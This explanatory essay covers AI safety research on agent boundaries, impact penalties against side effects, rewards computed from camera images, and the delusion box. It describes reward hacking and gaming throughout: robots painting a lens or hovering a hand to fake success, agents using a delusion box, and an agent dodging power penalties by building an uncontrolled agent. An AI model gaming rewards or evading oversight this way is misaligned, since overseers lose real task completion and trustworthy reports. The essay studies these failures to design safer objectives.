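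The thermostat's boundary could contain only the control box, or it could include the thermometer and the heater. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on what the person is doing. Many boundaries are possible, but that alone doesn't make agency depend on an observer's choice. A box with a thermometer and a box without one are different systems, so one may be an agent and the other not. Abel and colleagues anticipate a reply like this and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

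The second requirement is that the thermostat be the source of its actions. Abel and colleagues point to a method for finding agents in causal models. Its inventors say that its results depend on which variables the model includes. In a model with only the room's temperature, the control box and the heater, the box appears to decide when to heat. If we add the metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit, it is harder to find a step that the thermostat starts by itself.

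Experiments can rule out some causal models. If someone holds the strip still, the heater stops responding to the temperature, which a model without the strip can't explain. So the choice of variables is not completely arbitrary. But even a correct model of every part doesn't determine which steps count as the thermostat's own actions.

The argument about goals is harder to answer. Any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues note that an observer could attribute to a broken thermostat the goal of always giving the same output, or to a rock the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every system, because it makes every action optimal. Experiments help here too. If we turn the dial from 20 to 22 degrees, a working thermostat changes when it heats and the broken one does not. But no experiment can exclude the zero reward, so an observer needs another principle,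 such as preferring goals that lead to definite predictions.

The last requirement is adaptation. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it never changes this rule. Whether it is adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change. This looks like a disagreement about a word, because measuring the thermostat further would not settle it.

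These arguments show that "the thermostat is an agent" is an incomplete statement until the speaker specifies the boundary and the standards. Some choices of boundary and standards may still be better than others. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have formulas for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues offer no such formulas for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

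### Better and worse boundaries

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that this could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Such a principle would give us a reason to reject many possible frames. Describing a thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees lets us predict when the heater will run in cold weather, in mild weather and after someone opens a window. Including a nearby bookshelf in the thermostat's boundary lengthens the description without improving the predictions. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill doesn't improve on the predictions we can already make from gravity.

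Biehl proposes a measure that does not mention usefulness. The idea is that every part of a real entity makes the other parts more probable. For a pattern divided into parts, the measure is:

log₂ [P(whole pattern) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …)]

The pattern counts as an entity if this value is above zero for every way of dividing it. Suppose the robot's memory records "lamp on" half the time, its notebook says "lamp on" half the time, and both happen together 45 per cent of the time. The value for these two parts is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. If we add a coin that has landed heads in another room, the three together are not an entity, because the coin is independent of the robot and separating it from the memory and the notebook gives a value of zero.

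This measure excludes the coin, but it doesn't determine whether the notebook is part of the agent. Biehl's entities can overlap, so the memory might pass the test both alone and together with the notebook. Soap bubbles also pass, though Biehl does not consider them agents. Calculating the measure requires a list of variables and their probabilities in advance, and is infeasible for a large system without major approximations.

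The useful boundary for prediction depends on what someone wants to predict. Someone repairing the thermostat needs to think about the strip and the circuit, while someone estimating a heating bill can treat the thermostat and heater as one unit. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows different boundaries for different purposes.

To predict the robot's next motor command, a designer can treat the program alone as the agent and use its memory and the latest camera image. To predict whether the robot will find its charger tomorrow, it may be simpler to treat the program and the notebook as one system, because the same program with a different notebook could drive to a different room. Neither way of drawing the agent's boundary determines whether the robot is allowed to use up somebody else's notebook, so the designer has to specify that separately in the goal.

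## The robot and the vase: measuring side effects

A designer can mention the notebook in the robot's goal, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot should leave alone. Suppose the robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If its reward depends only on how soon it reaches the other side, it can earn more by knocking the vase over than by going around it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, used this example on AXRP in 2021 to explain side effects, which are changes to the environment that the agent did not need to make to achieve its objective. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that penalty would not stop the robot from breaking a mirror in the next room.

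An impact penalty replaces such a list with one general rule. The designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how much the agent changes its environment, without naming the changes in advance. Krakovna says that a rule like this may be easier to write down than everything people want, and could still prevent disasters. But measuring how much the environment has changed requires a description of its possible states, so the size of the penalty depends on the state representation.

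### Losing the ability to reach a state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(x; y)

Here x is the state the agent has reached, y is a baseline state, such as the one the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing, and d measures how far x falls short of y. β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and it will break them if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from making the omelette.

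One simple choice for d is whether the agent can get back from x to y. After the robot breaks a vase, it can't get back, so it gets the maximum penalty. The penalty would be the same for breaking a hundred vases, so after the first one the robot has no reason to be careful with the rest.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

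d(x; y) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(Reach(y, z) − Reach(x, z), 0), with the sum over all states z in S

Reach(x, z) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to z. If γ is 0.99 and the agent needs ten steps, Reach is about 0.90. If γ is 1, the measure is undiscounted, and Reach is the probability that the agent can ever get to z. The formula ignores gains, so it gives the average loss, over all states, in the agent's ability to reach them, compared with having done nothing.

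### Three small tests

"Having done nothing" can mean several things, and Krakovna and colleagues tested the alternatives in gridworlds, which are simulated environments made of a few squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, while the agent only has to reach another square. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end. In the last, a box blocks the way, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it. A slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Discounted relative reachability gave these results:

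| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| the starting state | takes the sushi away | keeps the vase safe | avoids the corner |
| no action since the start | leaves the sushi alone | puts the vase back on the belt | avoids the corner |
| no action at the latest step only | leaves the sushi alone | keeps the vase safe | avoids the corner |

When the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. If the baseline is the starting state, this counts as a loss, so the agent prevents the meal. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent collects its reward for saving the vase and then puts it back on the belt to match the baseline. The last baseline avoids both faults by comparing each action with skipping only that action. It also simulates what happens afterwards, so that putting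 a vase on a moving belt counts as breaking it.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test, 0.98 on the belt test and 0 on the box test, out of a best possible score of 1. So only the box test shows the penalty preventing a side effect, while the other two check whether the penalty causes new problems. The researchers supplied a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and chose the best β separately for each penalty in each environment.

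Inaction is a poor standard of safety for some tasks. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent judged against inaction is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty.

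### The vase and the air

A gridworld comes with a short list of states, but someone has to choose the states for a real room. The effect of that choice is easy to calculate using undiscounted reachability, with a robot that stands still as the baseline.

Suppose the only states are "intact" and "broken". If the robot stands still, it can reach both, since it can break the vase later. If it walks past the vase, it can also reach both, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase and nobody can repair the damage, the robot can no longer reach "intact", one of the two states, so the penalty is 1/2.

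Now suppose the representation also includes the air, with n possible configurations of its molecules. The robot's movement stirs the air, and collisions quickly magnify any disturbance, so the later positions of the molecules depend on whether the robot moved. To simplify, suppose half the configurations can occur only if the robot moves now, and the other half only if it stands still now. The vase can be intact or broken in each configuration, so there are 2n states. If the robot stands still, it keeps access to n of them. If it walks past the vase, it loses all n and gains the other n. The formula ignores the gain, so the penalty is n/(2n), or 1/2. If the robot breaks the vase, it also loses those n states, and the penalty is again 1/2.

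If the representation leaves out the air and the vase and records only something the robot can change back, such as its own position, neither action incurs a penalty.

| What the representation records | Penalty for walking past | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| the vase | 0 | 1/2 |
| the vase and the air | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose crossing the room is worth 10 by the direct path, which breaks the vase, and 9 by a detour, and that the robot receives the penalty once, when it arrives. If the representation records only the vase, the direct path is worth 10 − β/2 and the detour 9, so the robot takes the detour whenever β is above 2. If the representation also includes the air, the two routes are worth 10 − β/2 and 9 − β/2. The robot then breaks the vase if β is below 20 and stays where it is if β is above 20, so no value of β makes it take the detour. If the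 representation omits the vase, the robot takes the direct path whatever β is.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms. When ordinary actions such as moving strongly affect the environment, a heavy penalty leads the agent to do nothing, while a light one may let it cause harm, because the penalty can't distinguish harmful changes from chaotic ones.

The half-and-half split is an extreme case. If only a tenth of the configurations required the robot to move now, another tenth required it to stand still, and the rest were reachable either way, the penalty for walking past the vase would be 0.1 and the penalty for breaking it would still be 0.5. But the extreme case is more realistic, because the motion of a real gas is chaotic and almost every later microstate depends on whether the robot moved.

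Krakovna and colleagues also tested versions of the penalty that count gains as well as losses. With the air included, such a penalty would favour breaking the vase. The penalty for walking past the vase is 1, because the robot loses n states and gains n. The penalty for breaking it is only 3/4, because the robot gains just the n/2 new states in which the vase is broken.

Relative reachability can measure damage in an unexpected way even when the representation leaves out the air. Suppose a room contains 100 vases and the representation records the condition of each one, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ states. Breaking one vase makes half of those states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking two raises it to 3/4 and breaking ten to 0.999, so destroying the other 90 would add less than 0.001. If the representation records only how many vases are intact, there are 101 states, and each broken vase adds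 the same amount, 1/101. The penalty grows with the damage in both cases, as the inventors of relative reachability intended, but the representation determines how much each broken vase adds.

Listing 2¹⁰⁰ states would also be impossible in practice. The exact measure compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible in anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggest a sample of representative states, but someone again has to choose the sample. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that impact measures require the agent to observe the state, which advanced agents in open-ended environments can't fully do.

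### Billions of chosen variables

The problem with the air was known before anyone proposed relative reachability. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that everything an AI does or refrains from doing changes the arrangement of particles from then on, but nobody minds if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. They propose grouping possible worlds into cells by the values of a very large number of chosen variables, and penalising the AI only for changing the probabilities of the cells. Their example variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

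In their scheme, the designers switch the AI on with a signal that has a tiny chance of failing. X is the event that the signal gets through. One version of the penalty is:

impact = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|, with the maximum over all combinations V of values of the variables

The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure billions of variables. The definitions don't have to be exact either. The stock exchange variable could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds with no stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the number and variety of the variables. They expect that a powerful AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of them, and they think millions or billions of variables would be needed to constrain it.

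Using probabilities also handles some chaotic effects. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins by one vote. If the AI could not have foreseen this, Alice's chance of winning is about the same with X as without it, so the breakfast counts as low impact.

The formula itself has a weakness, because adding variables can make the penalty for the same act much smaller. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no variables, one of which records whether a vase is intact, and that without the AI each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. There are 1,024 cells, each with probability 1/1,024. If the AI is certain to break the vase, half the cells fall to 0 and the other half rise to 1/512. No cell changes by more than 1/1,024, so the impact is about 0.001. If the vase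 were the only variable, the impact would be 0.5.

Adding up the changes over all the cells and halving the total gives 0.5 in both cases, so the problem is taking the maximum, not the cells. The maximum does detect an AI that forces all ten variables to values it chooses, because one cell then goes from 0.001 to 1. This is closer to what Armstrong and Levinstein want to prevent. They offer the formula only as a possibility and say that softer versions might work.

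The choice of variables is harder to fix. The designers have to leave out anything too closely connected with the AI being on, such as its own electricity use, though they can include the electricity use of the whole county. If they leave out the vase and everything that depends on it, breaking it only moves the world to another microstate in the same cell, so it carries no penalty.

Recording only large-scale features does not solve this problem. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI that works out that its actions will unbalance the Earth very slightly, and that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different in a billion years. A record of large-scale features would still include that change. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what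 matters to people.

Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that designers may not find a safe weight for the penalty by starting with one so heavy that the AI does nothing and reducing it until the AI becomes useful. The AI may go directly from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, as the robot did at β = 20 when the representation included the air.

### An agent that cannot see the air

Krakovna has suggested that an agent's limited senses might partly determine which representation it uses. If the robot can't perceive air molecules, states that differ only in the molecules' positions look the same to it, as they do to people. Its representation then records only the vase, and the penalty works.

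She also gave a counterexample: a robot limited to human senses would miss some poisonous gases, as the heater's controller missed carbon monoxide. Suppose the states record whether the vase is intact and whether the air is poisonous, and nobody can clear the air once the gas is released. Releasing the gas makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. A robot that can't detect the gas distinguishes only the two states of the vase, so it receives no penalty for releasing the gas. A gas sensor fixes this case, but a sensor sensitive enough to warn of poison may also detect the smell of someone's lunch, and the designer has to decide which of these differences count.

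On AXRP, Krakovna says that an impact measure probably can't be useful unless it includes some information about human preferences. She mentions Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody may care if the water is ordinary, but the loss could be serious if it is some special kind, and the agent can't tell which it is from the bucket or the pool. She suggests that preferences could enter through the representation or through weights on the states.

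Weights alone don't help the robot with the air. Suppose the designer gives every state with an intact vase the same weight and every state with a broken vase a weight of 0. If the robot stands still, it can still reach n/2 intact states. If it walks past, it loses access to those states but gains access to n/2 other intact ones. If it breaks the vase, it can't reach any. Walking past and breaking the vase both lose access to half the total weight, so the penalty for each is still 1/2. The penalty works if the designer measures whether the robot can reach *any* state with an intact vase, because walking past doesn't change that. Krakovna has noted that relative reachability can use sets of states in this way. Each set is a cell, so the designer is again choosing a coarser representation.

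Lindner and colleagues agree that overly fine detail can mislead an agent. A shop's forecasting system, for example, does better with broad groups of customers than with a separate model of each one. But they see two problems with relying on coarse features. Chaos also affects some coarse features, such as the weather. And a capable agent may change its own features to predict better, in which case the designer no longer controls the level of detail.

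The weather's effect on the penalty depends on how well the agent can predict it. Suppose the robot estimates a 10 per cent chance of rain on a particular day next month, whether or not it crosses the room. Under a penalty based on probabilities, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, the rain adds nothing to the penalty for crossing. If the robot could calculate that crossing would bring rain and standing still would not, the two probabilities would become 1 and 0, and the same walk would get the highest possible penalty. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend keeping the agent ignorant, because it also needs good predictions to avoid side effects. Krakovna adds that if designers exempt chaotic effects from the penalty, an agent that can predict them might cause them on purpose, for example by steering a hurricane.

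Replacing the representation causes a different problem. An agent that learns its state from reward alone, as MuZero does, may leave the vase out of that state because the vase doesn't affect the score. To account for the vase, the designer could calculate the penalty from a separate description that training doesn't alter. That description must include what should stay unchanged, and the agent's inputs must still reach it intact. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar worry that, with a careless definition, a change in how the AI processes its inputs could change what the penalty measures.

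### Changes to the world, or to what agents can achieve

Alexander Turner, another researcher on side effects, thinks these difficulties come from defining impact as a change in the state of the world. In his post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argues that people find an event important when it changes how well they can get what they want. Losing your keys or failing an important exam matters a great deal to you, although it changes very little physically. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would change the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to us.

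Turner also argues that someone who has no idea what objects are made of and someone who knows about atoms should feel much the same about a $20,000 bonus. If impact were a matter of world states, he says, learning new physics should change people's sense of what is important, because it changes how they describe those states. The example is persuasive about how people judge importance but less informative about machines, because both people already divide the world into things such as money and rent.

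Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions that are separate from the agent's task. Naiff and Goel give the penalty for taking action a in state s as:

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, with both sums over the auxiliary rewards i

Qᵢ is Q*, the best achievable total, calculated for auxiliary reward i instead of the task, and ∅ is doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one for having an intact vase in the room and one for being near the window:

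| Auxiliary reward | Standing still | Walking past | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact vase | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| near the window | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The penalty for walking past is (0 + 1)/15, or about 0.07, and the penalty for breaking the vase is (10 + 1)/15, or about 0.73. The air makes no difference, because neither reward depends on it. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it also increases when the agent becomes *more* able to earn these rewards. Turner wants this, because an agent that gains control of a city's power supply becomes better at almost everything.

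Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability is close to a special case of this method. With one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the two measures agree under certain conditions, except in how they treat gains. Attainable utility also passed all three gridworld tests with the stepwise baseline. But with one reward per microstate, it would have the same problem with the air, so the result depends on which rewards the designer chooses.

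Turner answers that the set doesn't need to describe well what people value. Whatever its goal, an agent usually does better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. Large changes in the agent's power should therefore change how much reward it can attain, even if the rewards in the set are arbitrary. Turner cares about these changes because an AI could do catastrophic harm through them. He also says that the rewards can depend on the agent's observations, with no list of world states. Suppose one of the rewards is for blue pixels in the camera image, and the robot permanently paints part of a wall yellow. It can still look elsewhere, so the reward it can attain hardly changes, whereas relative reachability would count every state with an unpainted wall as lost.

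Krakovna replied that rewards chosen at random would mostly depend on things people don't care about. Suppose people care whether there is a vase in the room but not what colour it is. A reward for having a vase gives the same penalties whether or not the representation distinguishes blue vases from green ones. But if it does, a randomly chosen reward may be higher for blue vases, and repainting a vase then counts as impact. Air molecules provide far more distinctions of this kind, so a random reward over microstates would depend mainly on them. Calculating rewards from observations keeps out the molecules, but for the same reason as before, because the sensors can't distinguish them. A vase that is never in the camera's view doesn't affect a reward for blue pixels either.

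Filan, the host of AXRP, made a related objection. Any important use of a computer warms the air, which changes the weather and eventually who meets whom and which children are born. He thought that choosing auxiliary rewards amounts to choosing a representation. If that representation is too far from the one people care about, the penalty will either prevent the agent from doing anything realistic or fail to prevent harm. His impression, which he didn't hold firmly, was that fixing this would take about as much information from people as teaching the agent their values directly. He also thought "impact measure" is the wrong name for the method if it doesn't limit effects on the world.

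This disagreement arises partly because two different questions are involved. Turner's theory is about why people find events important, and people can know that losing their keys is a nuisance without a table of world states. The designer of a penalty, however, has to write down something a machine can calculate. Turner notes that a person's description of the world must at least allow them to represent what they care about, which rules out treating everything as a single state. For the vase, this requirement is the earlier rule about cells. If intact and broken vases share a cell, any reward defined on the cells is the same for both.

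An agent's own needs may lead it to represent anything that affects its task, but they give a robot no reason to represent a vase beside its path, which doesn't affect the task. One reader of Turner's post thought these needs would be enough to solve the problem, since a useful agent gives no weight to the air it displaces and will represent humans in detail if they can help or hinder it.

Another reader asked whose estimate of attainable utility the agent should preserve. People's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an agent could preserve their *expected* success by making them believe the ghosts are happy. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which a driver is heading for a cliff without realising it. If she keeps thinking, she will notice the danger and sharply lower her estimate of what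 she can achieve, so an agent that protects the estimate would distract her.

The boundary between agent and environment creates a separate difficulty for the claim about power. The penalty measures what the *agent* can achieve. Naiff and Goel report an argument that an agent can avoid penalties on gaining power by building another agent that it does not control. The new agent counts as part of the environment, so its power doesn't appear in the first agent's Q-values. This method doesn't work against penalties for losing abilities.

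The gridworld results can't settle the dispute, because the gridworlds' designers had already left out everything irrelevant. Lindner and colleagues note that later work has extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments, which are a better test but still far simpler than a room full of air. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's method by replacing the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts as the agent operates, with guarantees on how often violations occur, and by allowing any scoring function in place of Q-values. Adjusting the weight can't help when the penalty is the same for walking past a vase and breaking it, as the example with β showed. A different scoring function could help, if someone supplies one that depends on whether the vase is intact.

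*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent can do, when the concern is what people can do. It proposes an objective that preserves human power, drawing on earlier work that measures a person's empowerment by how much their actions can influence the state of the environment. Empowerment is usually measured in bits. If each action has one definite result, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about.

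This changes whose options count, but the number of options still depends on the representation. Suppose a person in a room can open the door, knock on it, wave or stand still. If the states record only whether the door is open, the person can bring about two states, which is 1 bit. If a robot locks the door, the person can bring about only one, which is 0 bits, so the measure registers the loss. If the states also record the positions of the air molecules, each of the four actions leads to a different state whether or not the door is locked. The person then has 2 bits in both cases, so the robot loses nothing by locking them in.

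## Reward computed from camera images

Impact penalties and measures of human power both start from a set of possible states, and a designer has to choose what information those states include. The designer can skip that step by using an observation-based objective, which is a reward calculated directly from the camera image.

Suppose a robot's task is to gather the blue blocks scattered around a room into a heap in front of a camera on the wall. At each step, its reward is the fraction of the camera image that is blue, from 0 for no blue to 1 for entirely blue.

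### Blue blocks and blue paint

Let the heap fill 30 per cent of the image. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot earns 0.3 a step as soon as it starts gathering. It could instead paint the camera lens blue, which earns nothing for five steps and then 1 a step. If the robot carries on forever, the discounted totals are:

gathering: 0.3/(1 − γ)

painting: γ⁵/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Gathering | Painting | Better plan |
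|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30 | 95 | paint |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.64 | paint, by a little |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | gather |

Painting gives the higher discounted return whenever γ⁵ is above 0.3, which means a discount factor above about 0.79. With this reward, the robot therefore does what the designer wanted only if it is short-sighted enough. The threshold also depends on how long painting takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, painting is still better if it takes fewer than 120 steps.

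If the robot has no paint and can only push blocks, gathering them is the best plan at every discount factor. But if the designer also moves the camera from the wall to the robot, the robot may not gather the blocks. It can drive up to a single block until the block fills the image, and leave the others where they are.

### What a single image leaves open

The designer could change the reward, for example by giving nothing for images that are more than 90 per cent blue. The robot could then hold a photograph of a heap of blocks in front of the lens. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Alexander Turner argues that there may be no workable reward for single images if the agent values long-term reward and can't see the whole world at once.

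Turner imagines a reward function that gives each image the rating a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Even that person couldn't rate a black image without knowing what else was going on, or a picture of people dying without knowing whether it was real, because the image doesn't contain that information. The designer therefore has to choose rewards based on the behaviour they will produce, which depends on what the agent can do. Turner concludes that no one can call a reward function safe or unsafe without specifying the environment.

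One reader thought this was a more general version of the worry about wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. Even an agent that cannot wirehead may find another high-reward plan that the designer didn't intend. In the reader's example, a reward for seeing blue works if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

Turner allows several exceptions. A reward based on the last few images has the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree if the observations are rich enough. The problem may not arise when people grade whole sequences of observations, since a recording of the episode might show the brush approaching the lens. If the agent can observe the complete state, there is always a reward function that makes only the desired behaviour optimal, at least in deterministic environments with finitely many states.

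Another reader asked whether an agent that sees everything would still show itself blue images if blue images earned the reward. It would, but Turner replied that his point was about whether a good reward function *exists*. With full observability, the designer can write a good reward function, but may still write a bad one.

Turner no longer endorses the post because he now thinks it misdescribes what rewards do. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent may not be aiming at reward. A robot that never tries painting the lens never receives the higher reward, so training never strengthens that behaviour. The totals of 30 and 95 therefore predict what an agent would do if it worked out the best plan for its reward function. For an agent shaped by trial and error, they show only what training would favour if the agent tried it.

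### Four things a utility function can measure

What an agent is aiming at may thus differ from the reward that trained it. The four possible inputs to a utility function give four versions of the robot:

| Input | Example | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| observations | share of blue in the image | a heap, or paint on the lens |
| environment states | number of blocks in the heap | a heap |
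| internal states | the number of blocks recorded in the robot's memory | a heap that it has counted, or a change to its memory |
| actions | number of times it closes its gripper on command | closing the gripper, with or without a block |

If the robot has no paint and can't edit its memory, all four versions may gather blocks. Giving it paint helps tell some of them apart, but not conclusively. A robot that leaves the lens alone may care about the blocks, or it may care only about images but assign a very low value to any image of a brush coming towards the lens. It may also not have realised that paint would work. Another type of utility function can usually fit the same behaviour, though it may need a long list of special cases. The simplest one that fits is a reasonable guess, but only examining how the robot makes its choices could confirm it.

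Behaviour occasionally rules out a type of utility function. Suppose the environment consists of one switch, which the robot can flip or leave alone at each step. If the robot valued one position more than the other, it would put the switch in that position and leave it there. So a robot that flips the switch forever can't have a utility function that depends only on the switch's position, unless it values both positions equally.

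### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the paint problem in its most general form. Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors, and can turn any observation into any other. The agent writes the program for the box as part of each action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its history. They ask which of four agents would use the box:

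- The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with the maximum, 1.
- The goal-seeking agent has to produce a particular kind of observation as soon as possible, and uses the box to produce it.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation, and sets the box to output something easy to predict.
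- The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It does not keep using the box, because a program it wrote itself can teach it little.

The agent needn't be certain that it has found such a box. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. If it uses the box, it expects at least P × 1 per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes it would get the full reward if there were no box. So it expects more reward from using the box whenever P is above 1/(2 − r̄). For the block-gathering robot, with r̄ at 0.3, this threshold is about 0.59.

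The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box would satisfy the goal in two steps and honest work would take six, the agent uses the box once P is above 2²⁻⁶, or 1/16.

In the second half of their paper, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that controls its own reward still has a use for the world and is not necessarily harmless. The reinforcement-learning agent can keep its reward at 1 for as long as its program survives, so under their assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It has to replace only the reward, not the rest of the observation, so it can still watch the world for threats.

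Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. The article *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### Utility computed from the agent's model

Hibbard accepts this analysis for utility functions that depend only on observations. He responds with the model-based utility described in the first section. For the block-gathering robot, utility would be the number of blocks in the heap according to the model, and painting the lens would not increase it.

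He tests the idea on two small worlds. The first has three yes-or-no variables that change in a fixed pattern, except for a 1 per cent chance of a disruption at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both its readings, which gives it a delusion box. Overwriting them would hide any disruption and make its guesses worse, so it leaves them alone.

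In the second world, a variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent has to predict each value one step ahead. If it keeps reading the variable, it is right three times out of four and guesses the fourth at random, for an average score of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its readings, its average score falls to 0.5.

Both examples reward the agent for knowing something, which makes honest observation valuable in itself. Hibbard gives this as the general reason such agents won't deceive themselves, since they need accurate probabilities to score well. This reason doesn't apply directly to gathering blocks. If the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a block is in the heap, looking will change the figure to 100 or 0, but the average is still 60. Looking helps only if the robot can act on what it finds. The robot still has no reason to paint the lens, because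 painting doesn't move any blocks, but it has a reason to keep the lens clean only while it needs the camera for its work.

Hibbard notes a similar limit. An agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment can predict everything that will happen, so it places no extra value on continuing to observe. He also acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof.

His restatement in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility function of this kind must depend on the entire history, because the agent builds its model from that history. Turner's argument is about rewards for one image or a few, so it doesn't apply to such a function. A reader of Turner's post made the same suggestion and said that it splits the problem into building an accurate model and identifying good and bad states within it.

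Both halves are difficult. For the first, Hibbard gives the example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards such failures as simpler and more basic than wireheading. The second half is difficult because the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to describe what to look for, such as "John Smith is healthy". That description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The guarded diamond poses the same problem of finding the intended object in the model.

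A description that matches the right things in ordinary situations may still fail when an agent searches hard for extreme ones. The reader who favoured model-based utility compared this to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier misidentify an object. An agent maximising "blue blocks" according to its model might build something that the model classifies as a huge heap of them but that people wouldn't recognise as one. The reader was hopeful because researchers have partly succeeded in making classifiers robust to such changes.

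Hibbard also proves that a model-based agent won't rewrite its utility function to make its job easier, because it judges the rewrite by its current function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, an assumption Ring and Orseau drop in their second scenario.

### Rewards from images in practice

Robots have exploited rewards from images by simpler means than a delusion box. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

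Turner later gave this method as an example of grading whole sequences. People saw a second or two of movement, but from only one angle, so a hand in front of an object looked much the same throughout as a hand around it. Grading sequences helps only when something in the sequence shows that the task wasn't done.

Later researchers replaced the human judges with vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) scored a simulated humanoid by how closely its image matched a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, though it learned to kneel only with the largest model tested. In preliminary tests, smaller models led to behaviour that looked like reward exploitation, which disappeared with larger models. The team had no independent measure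 of success and relied on people to judge the results.

Newer models still make serious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there, and only 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. These errors were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a vision-language model's judgements earned more and more reward on an assembly task without ever completing it.

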